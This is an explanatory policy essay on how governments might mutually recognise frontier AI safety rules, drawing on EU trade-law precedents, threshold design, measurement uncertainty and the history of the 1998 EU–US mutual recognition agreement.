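# Defining minimum safety thresholds for mutual recognition of AI rules

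## What mutual recognition of rules means

Under mutual recognition, two or more regulators each accept compliance with the others' rules, or the others' checks, in place of their own. European states have traded goods on this basis since a 1979 court judgment. Officials and researchers now propose it for frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time.

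An American company might let the United States government test such a model before release. The testing is voluntary, and *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, traces the scheme to an executive order of June 2026. If the company then offers the model in the European Union, it also has duties under the AI Act, which regulates the makers of the most capable models. Huijts's *Pacing Frontier AI Models* lists evaluation, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), risk mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity. The European Commission, which supervises these models, has to decide whether the American tests meet some of these duties or whether the company must repeat the work. Repeating the tests takes time and may reveal nothing new. If the Commission accepts the American tests, people in Europe are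 only as well protected as those tests allow.

Tshilidzi Marwala, in the United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, gives two reasons for countries to reach an arrangement on AI rules. Large firms can pay lawyers to work through dozens of regulatory regimes, but small firms cannot. Developers who find one country's safety audits too burdensome may also move their work to a country that requires less. Marwala recommends mutual recognition of "core safety standards" as part of the solution to both problems. Recognition addresses the second problem only if the core standards are substantive. Otherwise, it makes moving more attractive, because a model built under the lightest rules can then be sold in every participating country.

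If a country doesn't require safety checks, it has no requirement to waive when a developer has passed a foreign one. In Britain, developers choose whether to submit models to the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government's testing body. According to Mondaq's *AI Regulation Under Pressure*, Anthropic chose not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, the first time this had happened with a major model.

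### What regulators look at

Laws often identify frontier models by training compute, the number of arithmetic steps (called floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train them. They use this measure because models have tended to become more capable as developers use more compute to train them, a pattern known as "scaling laws". AISI used this correlation in its first year to choose which systems to test, and acknowledged that the correlation is imperfect and could lead it to miss some.

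Once a model is under review, regulators and developers run evaluations, which are structured tests of what the model can do or tends to do. Testers might give it a series of hacking exercises or ask it for help with a dangerous pathogen. The score can vary considerably with elicitation, the effort testers put into getting the best performance out of the model through prompts, tools and repeated attempts, so two honest laboratories can get different results for the same model. Guidance that AISI published in 2026 with partner institutes abroad treats the comparability of evaluations as a problem in its own right, which depends on both the settings under which the model produces its answers and the criteria for scoring them.

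A safety framework is a developer's written account of how it assesses severe risks, sets thresholds and applies safeguards. Developers first adopted these frameworks voluntarily. In May 2024, around the AI Seoul Summit, 16 companies agreed to safety commitments that the UK government announced with South Korea. They promised, among other things, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce. Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* reports that California now requires large developers by law to publish such frameworks, and has done so since January 2026.

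### Rules, results and assessors

"Accepting the American check" could mean at least three things in the case above, and each hands over something different.

The Commission could accept the American rule itself. A model that met American requirements would then not need to meet any European ones, and the United States would in effect set the level of protection in Europe.

Europe could instead keep its own rule and accept an American test result as evidence. A laboratory's report on the model's hacking ability would count towards the European duty to evaluate the model. Europe would still decide how safe the model must be, but would rely on the laboratory's measurements. This works as long as the laboratory measured what the European rule requires, which a report written for another purpose may not cover.

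Or the Commission could accept the laboratory's competence. It would first assess the laboratory's staff, independence and methods. After approving the laboratory, the Commission would rely on its signed reports without examining each one from scratch.

Results and assessors are both part of what trade lawyers call conformity assessment, the testing, inspection, audit or certification that shows whether a product or firm meets a rule. Some writers use "mutual recognition" for this alone, which causes much confusion. In the *Briefing Paper on Mutual Recognition Agreements* (2001) by TACD, a forum of American and European consumer groups, the parties to such an agreement accept each other's conformity assessment results, but the rules that the assessors apply may be those of the importing country. Inside the EU's market, member states also recognize each other's rules. *The contribution of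 mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation* (Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans, 2016) treats both kinds as mutual recognition. Its cases are the EU's internal market, the arrangement between Australia and New Zealand, and the EU–US agreement of 1998, much of which never worked.

### Neighbouring arrangements

Harmonisation means adopting the same rules. TACD describes it as turning two differing standards into one, which leaves no foreign rule to recognise. The AI Act is an example. Its full title, given on the European Commission's *AI Act* page, includes the phrase "laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence", and the same text applies to developers in Lisbon and Helsinki.

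Under equivalence, two regulators keep different rules, but one accepts compliance with the other's rule because it finds that rule at least as protective. The other regulator need not do the same. For instance, California, New York and Illinois let developers meet certain state duties by complying with federal rules that the state judges "substantially equivalent" or stricter, as Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* explains, but the federal government doesn't have to recognise state rules in return. Mutual recognition can rest on equivalence findings by both regulators, on harmonised rules, or on an outside standard that both accept.

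Data-protection "adequacy" is a one-way finding by the European Commission, under EU law, that a country outside the Union protects personal data well enough for companies to send data there without extra safeguards. The Commission made this finding for New Zealand in 2012. It assesses the country's legal protection of data as a whole, rather than a single product or test report. Unlike recognition of AI rules, which would govern what may enter the EU, adequacy governs what may leave it.

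Information sharing is the least demanding arrangement. AISI's *Deepening our partnership with the Australian AI Safety Institute* describes an agreement under which the British and Australian institutes collaborate on good practice in evaluation and share research findings. Neither institute has agreed to treat the other's findings as its own.

Two governments can do several of these things at once on the same subject. *Looking ahead* (2025), a study of possible cooperation between the EU's AI Office and the British institute, sorts tasks by how closely the two bodies could work together. On incident reporting, they could build a common registry. They could also align their definitions of an "incident" so that reports made in one system make sense in the other, or pass on the reports they receive, while each keeps the most sensitive cases to itself. On risk thresholds, the study links recognizing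 each other's risk measurements to aligning how they make them.

Howell and Ifayemi's *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency*, a report for the non-profit Partnership on AI, reaches a similar order of work through different reasoning. It uses the term "interoperability" for how well two sets of rules fit together and whether institutions can recognise each other's functions. It recommends that governments agree early on capability thresholds and on which models the rules cover, since the other requirements depend on that. It also warns against agreeing on a lowest common denominator, as the German government did in the lawsuit that produced the modern idea of mutual recognition.

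### Cassis de Dijon and the reserved core

In September 1976 Rewe-Zentral, an importer in Cologne, asked the German spirits monopoly for permission to import Cassis de Dijon, a French blackcurrant liqueur. The monopoly replied that Rewe needed no permission to import the drink but could not sell it, because German rules required fruit liqueurs to contain at least 25% alcohol and this one had between 15 and 20%. Rewe sued, and a German court referred the matter to the European Communities' Court of Justice (1979), which decided it as case 120/78.

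Germany defended the minimum by arguing that weak drinks create a tolerance for alcohol more easily than strong ones, and that they have an unfair price advantage because tax makes alcohol by far the most expensive ingredient. It also warned that if any drink that was legal in its home country could be sold everywhere, the lowest national limit would become the common one, and in an extreme case "a single Member State could enact legislation for the whole Community".

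The Court found neither ground sufficient. German shops already sold plenty of weak drinks, and people commonly diluted the strong ones. On fairness, buyers could get the information they needed from a label showing the origin and alcohol content. The Court saw no valid reason to keep out drinks "lawfully produced and marketed in one of the Member States".

In the second half of the judgment, which matters more here, the Court held that where no common rules exist, other states must accept an obstacle to trade if the national rule behind it is necessary to satisfy "mandatory requirements", in particular tax supervision, public health, fair commercial dealing and consumer protection. A state could therefore still insist on its own rule for these purposes if it could show that the rule was necessary. Germany lost because its minimum alcohol strength for liqueur failed that test.

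In Cassis de Dijon, the court answered the warning about the lowest standard only for alcohol, where a label is enough because the drinker can read it. That answer applies poorly to frontier AI. If someone uses a model to break into a hospital's network, a notice on the model does nothing for the patients, who never bought it. Most of the harms that worry governments about frontier models fall on outsiders in this way, so the reserved core would have to provide far more of the protection than it did for drinks.

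Pelkmans's *Mutual Recognition in Goods and Services* concludes that the Cassis principle by itself contributed only modestly to free movement in the single market. A trader who relied on it might have to argue, product by product, that the importing state's rule was unnecessary. Full harmonisation was no quicker. The Commission had proposed common rules for alcohol in December 1976, and the governments still had not approved them when the Court ruled in Cassis more than two years later.

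In its *Council Resolution of 7 May 1985 on a new approach* (1985), the Council of the European Communities set out a method for harmonising only essential safety requirements. Under this "New Approach", legislation sets those requirements for a whole class of products, and standards bodies write the technical detail. The standards are voluntary, but authorities must presume that a product made to them meets the essential requirements. A manufacturer may use another design but must then prove that it also meets the requirements.

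Under the New Approach resolution, recognition came with a common written minimum and a way to suspend recognition when that minimum failed. The essential requirements had to be "worded precisely enough" to create obligations that authorities could enforce, and certifiers had to be able to apply them straight away, even where no standard yet existed. A requirement that products be "safe" would have been too vague. Under the safeguard clause, a state that finds a product dangerous must take it off the market or restrict it, even if its paperwork is in order, and must tell the Commission whether the fault lies in the product, in how someone applied the standard, or in the standard itself. If the Commission agrees, the other states must act as well.

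### How things stand for frontier AI

As of early December 2026, no treaty or statute provides for mutual recognition of frontier AI rules. The American state clauses provide only one-way recognition, and Congress has not passed a comprehensive federal law to which they could apply.

The AI Act comes closest to mutual recognition of rules in Article 39, which allows for recognition of assessors. Under the European Commission's *Article 39* text, as consolidated in July 2026, an assessment body set up under the law of a non-EU country may do the work of a "notified body", the Act's name for an approved independent assessor. The EU must first have concluded an agreement with that country, and the body must meet the requirements that Article 31 sets for assessors in the EU or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 39* page pairs the provision with recital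 127, which links it to the EU's World Trade Organization commitments on technical barriers to trade and favours recognising competent bodies' results wherever the bodies are based.

The foreign assessor would still be checking against European requirements. Article 39 is also in the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications or a safety component in a surgical robot. The duties on general-purpose models are in a separate chapter, and the Act's definition of conformity assessment, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 39*, refers only to the requirements for high-risk systems. An approved laboratory in Canada or Japan might one day certify a medical product built on a frontier model, but Article 39 does not authorize it to certify the model itself.

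International statements have moved towards common measurement. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by Government.nl, was signed by nine heads of state and government, including those of Britain, Canada, France and Japan, and by nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. On 9 November they committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publishing non-sensitive findings in a standard format. They also recognised the value of classifying incidents in the same way. They did not promise to accept one another's rules or findings, and neither the United States nor China signed the declaration.

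OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* of 21 September proposes that national and international standards complement each other, with shared measurements and common protocols for reporting incidents. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* reports that the proposal would not automatically lead to licensing or mandatory review before release. Such standards could help regulators use one another's test results, but they would not settle what a developer must do after a bad result.

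Governments have been promising for some time to settle the minimum level of safety. At Seoul in May 2024, 27 of them and the EU committed to developing shared risk thresholds and interoperable safety testing, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported. More than two years later, in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland, 22 leaders asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed". The call is not binding, and Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out that it does not specify those thresholds.

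## What a minimum safety threshold contains and when two can be compared

Regulators must specify seven things to define a threshold: who and what it covers, the harm it addresses, the quantity to measure, how to measure it, the limit and its margin for error, the duty that follows, and the proof that a developer has complied. Laws on older hazards often specify all seven. The European Union's *Directive 2003/10/EC* (2003), which protects workers from noise, is a compact example.

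| Element | Noise at work |
|---|---|
| Coverage | Employers, for any work likely to expose workers to risks from noise |
| Harm in view | Damage to health and safety, in particular to hearing |
| Quantity | Average noise over a nominal eight-hour day, in decibels, and peak sound pressure |
| Procedure | An ISO standard defines the average; competent services take the measurements, and any samples must represent the worker's own exposure |
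| Limit and margin | 87 decibels; assessors must take measurement error into account |
| Duty | Above 80 decibels, employers must offer ear protectors. From 85, workers must wear them, and above 85 employers must run a noise-reduction programme. Above 87, employers must bring exposure down at once |
| Proof | A written and up-to-date risk assessment, and measurement data that the employer keeps for later consultation |

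Small details in such a rule can change what an employer must do. Under the directive, assessors count the effect of ear protectors when they check the limit of 87 decibels, but not when they check the values of 80 and 85. Suppose a machine produces 95 decibels and the worker's ear protectors remove 20. The worker hears 75, which is within the limit, but the employer must still run a programme to reduce the noise. If a second country used the same three numbers but counted ear protectors for all of them, an employer there could leave the machine as it was.

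### The same sentence under two regulators

Suppose two regulators adopt identical wording for frontier models: "a model must not give serious help with cyberattacks". If they leave any element of the threshold undefined, that alone could lead them to disagree about every model they examine.

One regulator might apply the sentence only to models the public can use, while the other also covers models a company runs internally. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) estimated how much extra damage a highly capable model would cause each year under different kinds of access. Their estimate for public access was far above their reference point of $1 billion, and only the estimate for internal use was clearly below it. They chose many of the inputs themselves, and make strong claims only about public access. The regulators also have to decide who is responsible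 when a start-up turns another company's model into a hacking tool. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found little practical guidance on drawing such boundaries.

Whether a model gives "serious help" depends on the baseline. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers compare a model's risk with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's model. If a competitor has already released a model that writes working exploits, another such model adds little risk compared with the competitor's model, but a good deal compared with the world before that release. Total risk can then rise gradually while every developer truthfully reports a small increase.

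*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) traces part of the divergence between European and international AI standards to incompatible definitions of "risk". ISO's general risk-management standard, for instance, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes opportunities as well as harm.

The regulators may also measure different quantities. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold depends on outcomes and applies when a model adds expected harm "at severe scale". OpenAI's "High" level depends on what the model can do, such as automating an attack on a reasonably well-defended target from start to finish. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could therefore reach OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. This might happen if few attackers had access to it.

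If the regulators agree to measure ability with a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, they must also agree on how many tokens (the chunks of text a model processes) the model may use. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance on this exercise by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. If the limits differ, a model that never finishes the attack in one regulator's laboratory might finish it in the other's.

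Every measurement has some error, so a limit needs a rule for doubtful results. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the international body for legal measurement, separates the limit on the true value from the limit on the measured value, and calls the gap between them a guard band. Suppose waste water may contain at most 10 nanograms of mercury per litre, and the guard band is 1. A cautious inspector passes only samples that measure 9 or less, while a lenient one passes anything up to 11. Both enforce a limit of 10, but they disagree about every sample that measures between 9 and 11. The guide leaves this choice to business or policy, because it determines whether the public or the producer bears more of the risk of a wrong decision. The noise directive also leaves the choice open.

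The same difficulty affects a proposal by Anterola and colleagues that a model should need stronger safeguards once its rate of completing the whole simulated attack is distinguishable from zero. They would judge this by whether the lower end of a confidence interval is above zero. With the Clopper–Pearson interval they use, that happens as soon as one attempt succeeds, so the result depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has about a 40% chance of at least one success in 10 attempts, and a 92% chance in 50. Anterola and colleagues rightly insist that testers fix the number of attempts in advance, and two regulators would have to fix the same number.

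Two model releases in April 2026 show the effect of omitting the duty. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the simulated attack in 2 of 10 attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. OpenAI classified its model as High under its safety framework, introduced safeguards and started a trusted access programme. Anthropic's framework contained no cyber threshold, so its thresholds did not require whatever precautions the company took. An earlier version of the framework had named cyberattacks as a possible serious risk but left the threshold undecided.

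Finally, one regulator might accept a developer's signed statement as proof, while the other demands an audit. An outside laboratory can repeat a standard hacking test, but to verify that safeguards keep attackers out, it would need much more information from the developer. This includes how often false identities pass identity checks, how often users evade monitoring, and how well the developer protects the model's weights, the files that would let a thief run the model.

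### Triggers, limits, floors and ceilings

The European Union's workplace noise directive sets triggers at 80 and 85 decibels, which an employer may exceed but then has extra duties. It also sets a limit of 87 decibels, which no employer may exceed. People use "threshold" for both triggers and limits, so two governments can announce the same threshold and mean different things by it.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends using training compute as a first filter and capability as the main trigger for safeguards. Limits on risk itself would help set the capability triggers, and could guide decisions more directly as risk estimates improve. Other industries already have risk limits. In American aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

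Some regulators use two thresholds. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. Between the two, an operator must typically keep reducing the risk until the cost of a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. If another country copied only the 1 in 10,000 threshold, its operators could stop reducing the risk once it fell below that level.

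A floor is the least protection that a regulator's rules must require, and a ceiling is the most they may require. The two are easy to confuse when a rule limits something harmful. The directive's limit of 87 decibels is the most noise a worker may receive, but it is a floor because it is one of the directive's "minimum requirements" for protection. A country that chose 83 would be above the floor, because it would protect workers more. The Cassis judgment, by contrast, imposed a ceiling by allowing Germany to require a label on imported liqueur but not a minimum alcohol content.

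Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum with a shared measuring procedure, which they call "harmonization". Any company could still set stricter thresholds for itself.

### Process, design and outcome

Rules also differ in what they regulate. The noise directive contains process rules, such as the duty to assess and record exposure, and design rules, such as the duty to put signs around very noisy areas. Its limit of 87 decibels is an outcome rule. For a frontier model, a process rule might require tests of hacking ability before release, a design rule might require a particular training method, and an outcome rule might cap the expected damage from misuse.

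Process rules are the easiest to compare on paper but the least informative about safety, since two developers can follow the same steps and pose very different risks. Outcome rules are much more informative if someone can measure the outcome. General AI rules tend towards process because they have to cover many sectors. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) argues that standards for AI in general can specify methods, processes and evidence, but cannot set performance thresholds that are meaningful in every sector, because AI is usually one component of a larger system. A threshold for a single harm, such as help with cyberattacks, avoids part of this problem.

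### Principles and specific rules

A regulator could set a principle, such as that frontier models "should be safe and secure", or a specific rule that prescribes the test, the number of attempts and the passing score. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) treats these as two ends of a spectrum. Specific rules give developers more certainty than principles and are easier and cheaper to enforce, but they go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better to new circumstances and suit a regulator that does not yet know which behaviour would best serve its aim.

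Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles, under close supervision by regulators and outside parties, and moving towards rules over time. Their advice assumes, among other things, that developers are best placed to invent safety practices and that regulators are better at judging those practices than at writing detailed rules. They accept that a more rule-based approach might be better if such assumptions are wrong.

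That advice concerns a regulator that supervises developers itself. Mutual recognition strengthens the case for specific rules, because officials decide much of what a principle means when they apply it. A foreign regulator that accepts compliance with a principle such as "safe and secure" is therefore accepting those officials' judgement.

It is also easy to find agreement between rules when they are described in general terms. *SCITUS* (2026), a framework for organisations that must follow several sets of Canadian AI rules, maps 127 requirements from five jurisdictions and finds that differently worded rules often serve the same functions, such as risk assessment and transparency. This can help an organisation build one compliance programme, but it is much less useful to a regulator deciding on recognition, because two laws can both require a risk assessment and define unacceptable risk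 differently.

A threshold can combine detailed and broad requirements. Regulators could specify the measuring procedure in detail, since their results are not comparable without it, and state the duty to apply safeguards more broadly, so that developers can adopt better ones as they appear.

### Comparing regimes component by component

Suppose two regimes, A and B, both have rules on the same required components, such as evaluation, incident reporting and audit. B is at least as strict as A only if it is at least as strict on every component. If B requires more thorough audits but A requires faster incident reports, neither regime ranks above the other.

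The more components a threshold has, the less likely one regime is to be stricter on all of them. If a coin toss decided which of two regimes was stricter on each component, the same regime would be stricter on both of two components half the time, on all of four 12.5% of the time, and on all of eight less than 1% of the time. Real laws are more consistent than that, because a cautious legislature tends to be cautious throughout, but with many components, each regime will still usually be stricter on some.

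European and American negotiators faced this problem with cars. According to SAFER, one of the institutes that did the research, an American industry group sponsored a study during talks on a transatlantic trade agreement to find out whether cars built to each side's rules were essentially equivalent in safety. *Comparing motor-vehicle crash risk of EU and US vehicles* (2015) found that cars meeting European standards had a lower risk of serious injury in frontal and side crashes, while cars meeting American standards had a lower risk of injury in rollovers.

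Even the comparison on one component was uncertain. ETSC's *TTIP and Vehicle Safety*, a briefing by a European road safety group, emphasised the result for frontal and side crashes on American roads, where the estimated risk was about a third lower for European cars (0.023) than for American ones (0.035). But the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.051 lower to 0.027 higher for European cars, which is too wide to establish either that they were safer in these crashes or that the two kinds were equally safe.

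The research also concerned the people inside the cars, so a finding of equal safety would have left out everyone else on the road. Planetizen's *Inferior US Vehicle Standard Threaten European Safety* notes that European rules had required car fronts that protect pedestrians since the mid-2000s, but the United States had not.

Food regulators have a procedure for comparing safety measures without ranking whole systems. Under the *Guidelines on the Judgement of Equivalence of Sanitary Measures* (2003) from Codex Alimentarius, the international food standards body, the exporting country first identifies the measure it wants to replace with its own. The importing country explains that measure's purpose and the level of protection it achieves, and states as precisely as possible an "objective basis for comparison". This basis will probably be a number for a specific requirement, such as a limit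 on a hazard in food, and a qualitative description for a country's food laws and institutions. The exporting country must then show that its own measure achieves the importing country's level of protection. If the importing country refuses to accept the measure, it must give reasons. Measures the two countries have not examined in this way must still meet the importing country's requirements.

### Why "substantially equivalent" needs weights

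If regulators want to call two whole regimes "substantially equivalent" when each is stricter on some components, they have to decide how much each component matters. The table scores two invented regimes, North and South, from 0 to 10 on four components.

| Component | North | South | Weight if prevention matters most | Weight if response matters most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation before release | 8 | 5 | 40% | 20% |
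| Independent audit | 7 | 3 | 30% | 15% |
| Incident reporting | 4 | 9 | 15% | 35% |
| Power to withdraw a model | 5 | 8 | 15% | 30% |
| **Total, prevention weights** | **6.65** | **5.45** | | |
| **Total, response weights** | **5.55** | **7.00** | | |

North ranks higher under one set of weights and South under the other. A regulator that thinks the worst harms are irreversible has good reason to stress prevention, while one that expects tests to miss many dangers has good reason to stress response. More data might narrow their disagreement, but part of it is about which mistakes are worse.

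The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a manual for building rankings and indices, states that "weights are essentially value judgements". This applies to equal weights too. Here, they give South a narrow lead of 6.25 to 6.00. If someone splits evaluation into cyber evaluation and biological evaluation, and each regime keeps its old score on both, North leads by 6.4 to 6.0, even though neither country has changed its law.

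A weighted total also lets a high score on one component make up for a low score on another. South's excellent incident reporting, for example, offsets its weak audits. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores instead of adding them, penalises low scores more heavily, though high scores can still partly offset them. With equal weights on the original four components, it reverses the ranking and puts North just ahead, by 5.79 to 5.73, so the choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of weights.

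People who grade AI safety already use such weights. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives each criterion a percentage. Setting a risk tolerance, for example, carries 35% of the marks in its part of the assessment, and 80% of those marks are for defining the tolerance. Readers can see and dispute these weights, which is better than a bare verdict of "equivalent".

A threshold can also require every condition to be met. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) does this when it rates jurisdictions on their rules for AI agents. A jurisdiction reaches the top tier only if it meets all five conditions, including human oversight and traceability, so strong oversight cannot make up for missing traceability.

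Suppose North and South agreed on a minimum score of 5 for every component. North would fail on incident reporting and South on independent audit, and each would know what to fix. They would still have to make value judgements when they chose the components and minimums, but they would make them openly and before they knew which developer or country would benefit.

### What a common floor saves, and what it may cost

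If six regulators judge one another's regimes separately, each has to assess five others, which makes 30 one-way findings. With a common floor, they need only six, one for each regime. In general, *n* regulators need *n*(*n* − 1) findings without a common floor and *n* with one, so ten regulators would need 90 or 10. If one of the six later changes its law, a common floor requires one new finding instead of five. However, all six must trust whoever makes that finding, and changing the floor means assessing every regime again.

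Passing the test shows that a regime is adequate, but the six regimes may still differ in strictness. This leads to the main objection, that the minimum tends to become the maximum. Suppose one regulator requires more than the minimum. Foreign developers can enter its market by meeting the minimum at home, while its own developers must meet the stricter rule. The domestic developers will complain, with some justice, that the rule handicaps them without keeping riskier models out. The regulator then has a strong incentive to relax it.

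Anterola and colleagues argue that competitive pressure works in the other direction. Without common minimums, a company that adopts weak thresholds pushes its competitors to do the same, and a floor reduces that pressure. Both arguments can be right, because a floor stops standards from falling below it but also makes higher standards harder to maintain. A floor set well below current good practice could therefore leave people less safe than before.

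Regulators can protect stricter standards by listing the points on which each may keep its own rule and apply it to foreign and domestic developers alike. Trade law offers a precedent. Codex Alimentarius notes that World Trade Organization members may protect health more strictly than its standards do if they base the measure on a risk assessment and either have a scientific justification or have chosen a higher level of protection.

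The noise directive needs no such list, because a factory stays in one country and the stricter limit there applies to everyone who works in it. But a model can serve users in all six countries at once. One country might therefore accept foreign tests of hacking ability but still require developers to test safeguards in its own language. A developer would then run one extra test instead of a second full assessment. The list has to be short and fixed in advance, and it has to state the evidence that each point requires. If regulators could add to it at any time, developers would soon have to satisfy six separate regimes again.

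## Why recognition fails when regulators define the required parts differently

A regulator that recognises foreign rules or checks relies on foreign bodies for part of its public's protection. Firms have some choice about where they comply. If the agreement leaves a required component undefined, each regulator interprets it in its own way, and firms tend to choose the most lenient interpretation. On this argument, everyone gets only the protection which that interpretation provides, unless a stricter regulator notices and withdraws, which ends the arrangement.

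Economists use the term "regulatory arbitrage" for choosing a jurisdiction because its rules are lighter. Without it, a difference in wording would do much less damage, because each firm would still answer to the regulator closest to its customers.

### How far each step of the argument holds

How much authority a regulator gives up depends on what it recognises. The *Agreement on Mutual Recognition between the European Community and the United States* (1998) required regulators to give up very little formal authority. Each side accepted the other's tests and inspections but kept its own rules and level of protection. If a product seemed dangerous, the importing regulator could recall or ban it immediately and had 15 days to explain why. TACD, the forum of consumer groups, still objected that the annex on medical devices moved regulatory duties to private bodies in another country, and that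 looser oversight gives industry more room to evade the rules. The importing regulator could still act, but it now relied on others to collect the facts, and its right to recall a product was of little use if it never heard about the fault.

A drug company can't easily move a factory to get a different regulator, but people in licensed occupations can move much more easily. *Mutual recognition schemes*, a review by the Productivity Commission, an Australian government advisory body, lists "shopping and hopping" among the concerns about recognition of these occupations, meaning that someone registers where the requirements are lightest and then works elsewhere. For AI, Marwala's article for the United Nations University compares developers to merchants who avoided a king's tax by docking a few miles along the coast. He gives no example of a developer that has moved for this reason, so the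 comparison is still a prediction. With recognition, though, a developer could leave its staff and computers where they are and change only which regulator checks the model first.

There is good evidence that regulators fill gaps in the rules differently. The EU lets "notified bodies", its approved independent assessors, compete for customers across the single market. According to *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation*, the criteria governments used to choose these assessors were at first too vague, and some governments favoured domestic bodies without the necessary competence or experience. A weak assessor in one country could then approve products for the whole market. In 2008 the EU introduced clear quality criteria, a single accreditation body in each country and peer review. The number of notified bodies fell considerably because many had to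 give up work they could not do well.

Whether all this leads to weak protection or to withdrawal is harder to predict, and three well-documented cases ended in different ways.

### The EU–US agreement of 1998

The 1998 agreement had annexes for six sectors. Only the annexes on telecommunications equipment and electromagnetic compatibility (whether a device disturbs other devices nearby) work. *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation* estimated that these two account for about a fifth of the trade the whole agreement was meant to cover. The annex on recreational boats stopped operating in 2006, and those on electrical safety, medical devices and medicines were not working in 2016.

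In both sectors where recognition works, a laboratory can measure much of what the importing country wants to know and compare it with a technical limit. This leaves less room for interpretation than an inspector's judgment of a factory. Commercial pressure also helped, because telecommunications equipment has to work with other companies' equipment and its makers have supply chains in many countries, which makes testing delays expensive.

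Mutual recognition of electrical safety testing failed for a different reason. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace safety agency, requires employers to use electrical equipment that an approved independent laboratory has tested and certified. According to Safety+Health's *OSHA decides against using EU's electrical safety system*, manufacturers in the EU declare that their own products are safe, and authorities check the products once they are on sale. To get round this difference, the annex allowed European laboratories to gain the same status as American ones and said that OSHA "shall rely" on European authorities to inspect them on site.

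In January 2003 the EU suspended its side of the annex. In its *Council Decision of 21 January 2003 suspending the Community obligations* (2003), the Council of the European Union complained that the United States had not followed the agreed procedures for recognising European laboratories. It also said the United States had failed to maintain authorities capable of carrying out the annex, citing in particular OSHA's reliance on European site visits. This is only the European side of the dispute, but if it is right, the case counts against a simple version of the argument. The wording was clear and OSHA did not act on it, so a definition is not enough if the agency that has to apply it lacks the power or the will to do so.

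Nobody repaired this annex. The European Commission later asked OSHA to accept manufacturers' declarations for some electrical products, arguing that the American system was a barrier to trade. OSHA asked for public comments in 2008 and rejected the proposal in December 2010. The two sides disagreed on whether an independent laboratory had to test the product at all, and a shared definition of a competent laboratory could not have settled that.

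For marine equipment, negotiators avoided such disagreements by limiting which products the agreement covered. According to the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR), officials compared the two sides' requirements for each product and included only those with identical or equivalent requirements. Many of these requirements already came from the same international convention on safety at sea. The agreement took effect in July 2004 and initially covered 43 products, including fire doors, compasses and distress signals.

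### How the medicines annex stalled and came back

The medicines annex was supposed to stop European and American inspectors from visiting the same drug factories. Inspectors check "good manufacturing practice", the methods and controls that keep a drug pure and at the right strength. The negotiators could not agree on a definition of this term, so they printed two and noted that they had "agreed to revisit these concepts".

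The American definition refers to legal requirements for the methods, facilities and controls used in making a drug. The European one describes a part of quality assurance, including the system by which the manufacturer receives the product's specifications from the marketing licence holder and ensures that the product meets them. An inspector who followed only the American wording might pass a factory without examining that system.

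The annex also required each side to find the other's regulatory system "equivalent", meaning comparable enough for its inspection reports to provide adequate information. An appendix listed about 30 criteria, such as "appropriate staffing and resources" and "adequate" preparation for inspections. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American medicines regulator, had three years to judge the systems of 15 European countries by these criteria.

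Eight months into that period, GAO's *Mutual Recognition Agreement* (1999), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the FDA had still not decided how to apply the criteria. The agency had a timetable and a cost estimate of about $10 million, including some 125 staff-years of work. But its officials admitted they had not yet identified which features of their own system another country's system must share. They expected the assessment teams to work this out as they went, using early decisions to guide later ones.

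By then the two sides had dealt with the double definition by assigning one paragraph to the FDA and the other to the European countries. FDA officials told GAO that an identical definition was not essential because they were assessing whole regulatory systems. That is reasonable in principle, since two countries can describe good manufacturing differently and inspect factories equally well. But this approach depended on the test of equivalence, which the FDA had not defined.

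The annex never fully took effect, and definitions were only part of the problem. The trade journal PharmTech lists the confidentiality of commercial information among the main issues on both sides. According to the FDA's *U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement Frequently Asked Questions and Answers* (2023), in 2012 Congress first allowed the agency to share certain trade secrets from inspections with foreign governments without the company's written consent. Before then, European regulators would have lacked some of the information they needed even if the definitions had been perfect.

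In 2017 the two sides replaced the annex. The new text, in the European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Decision on determining the Union position* (2017), has a single definition of good manufacturing practice. It also states that accepting a foreign inspection document means "to rely on the factual findings" in it. The importing regulator still decides how to respond to those findings, so the FDA and a European authority can use the same report of a contaminated production line and impose different penalties.

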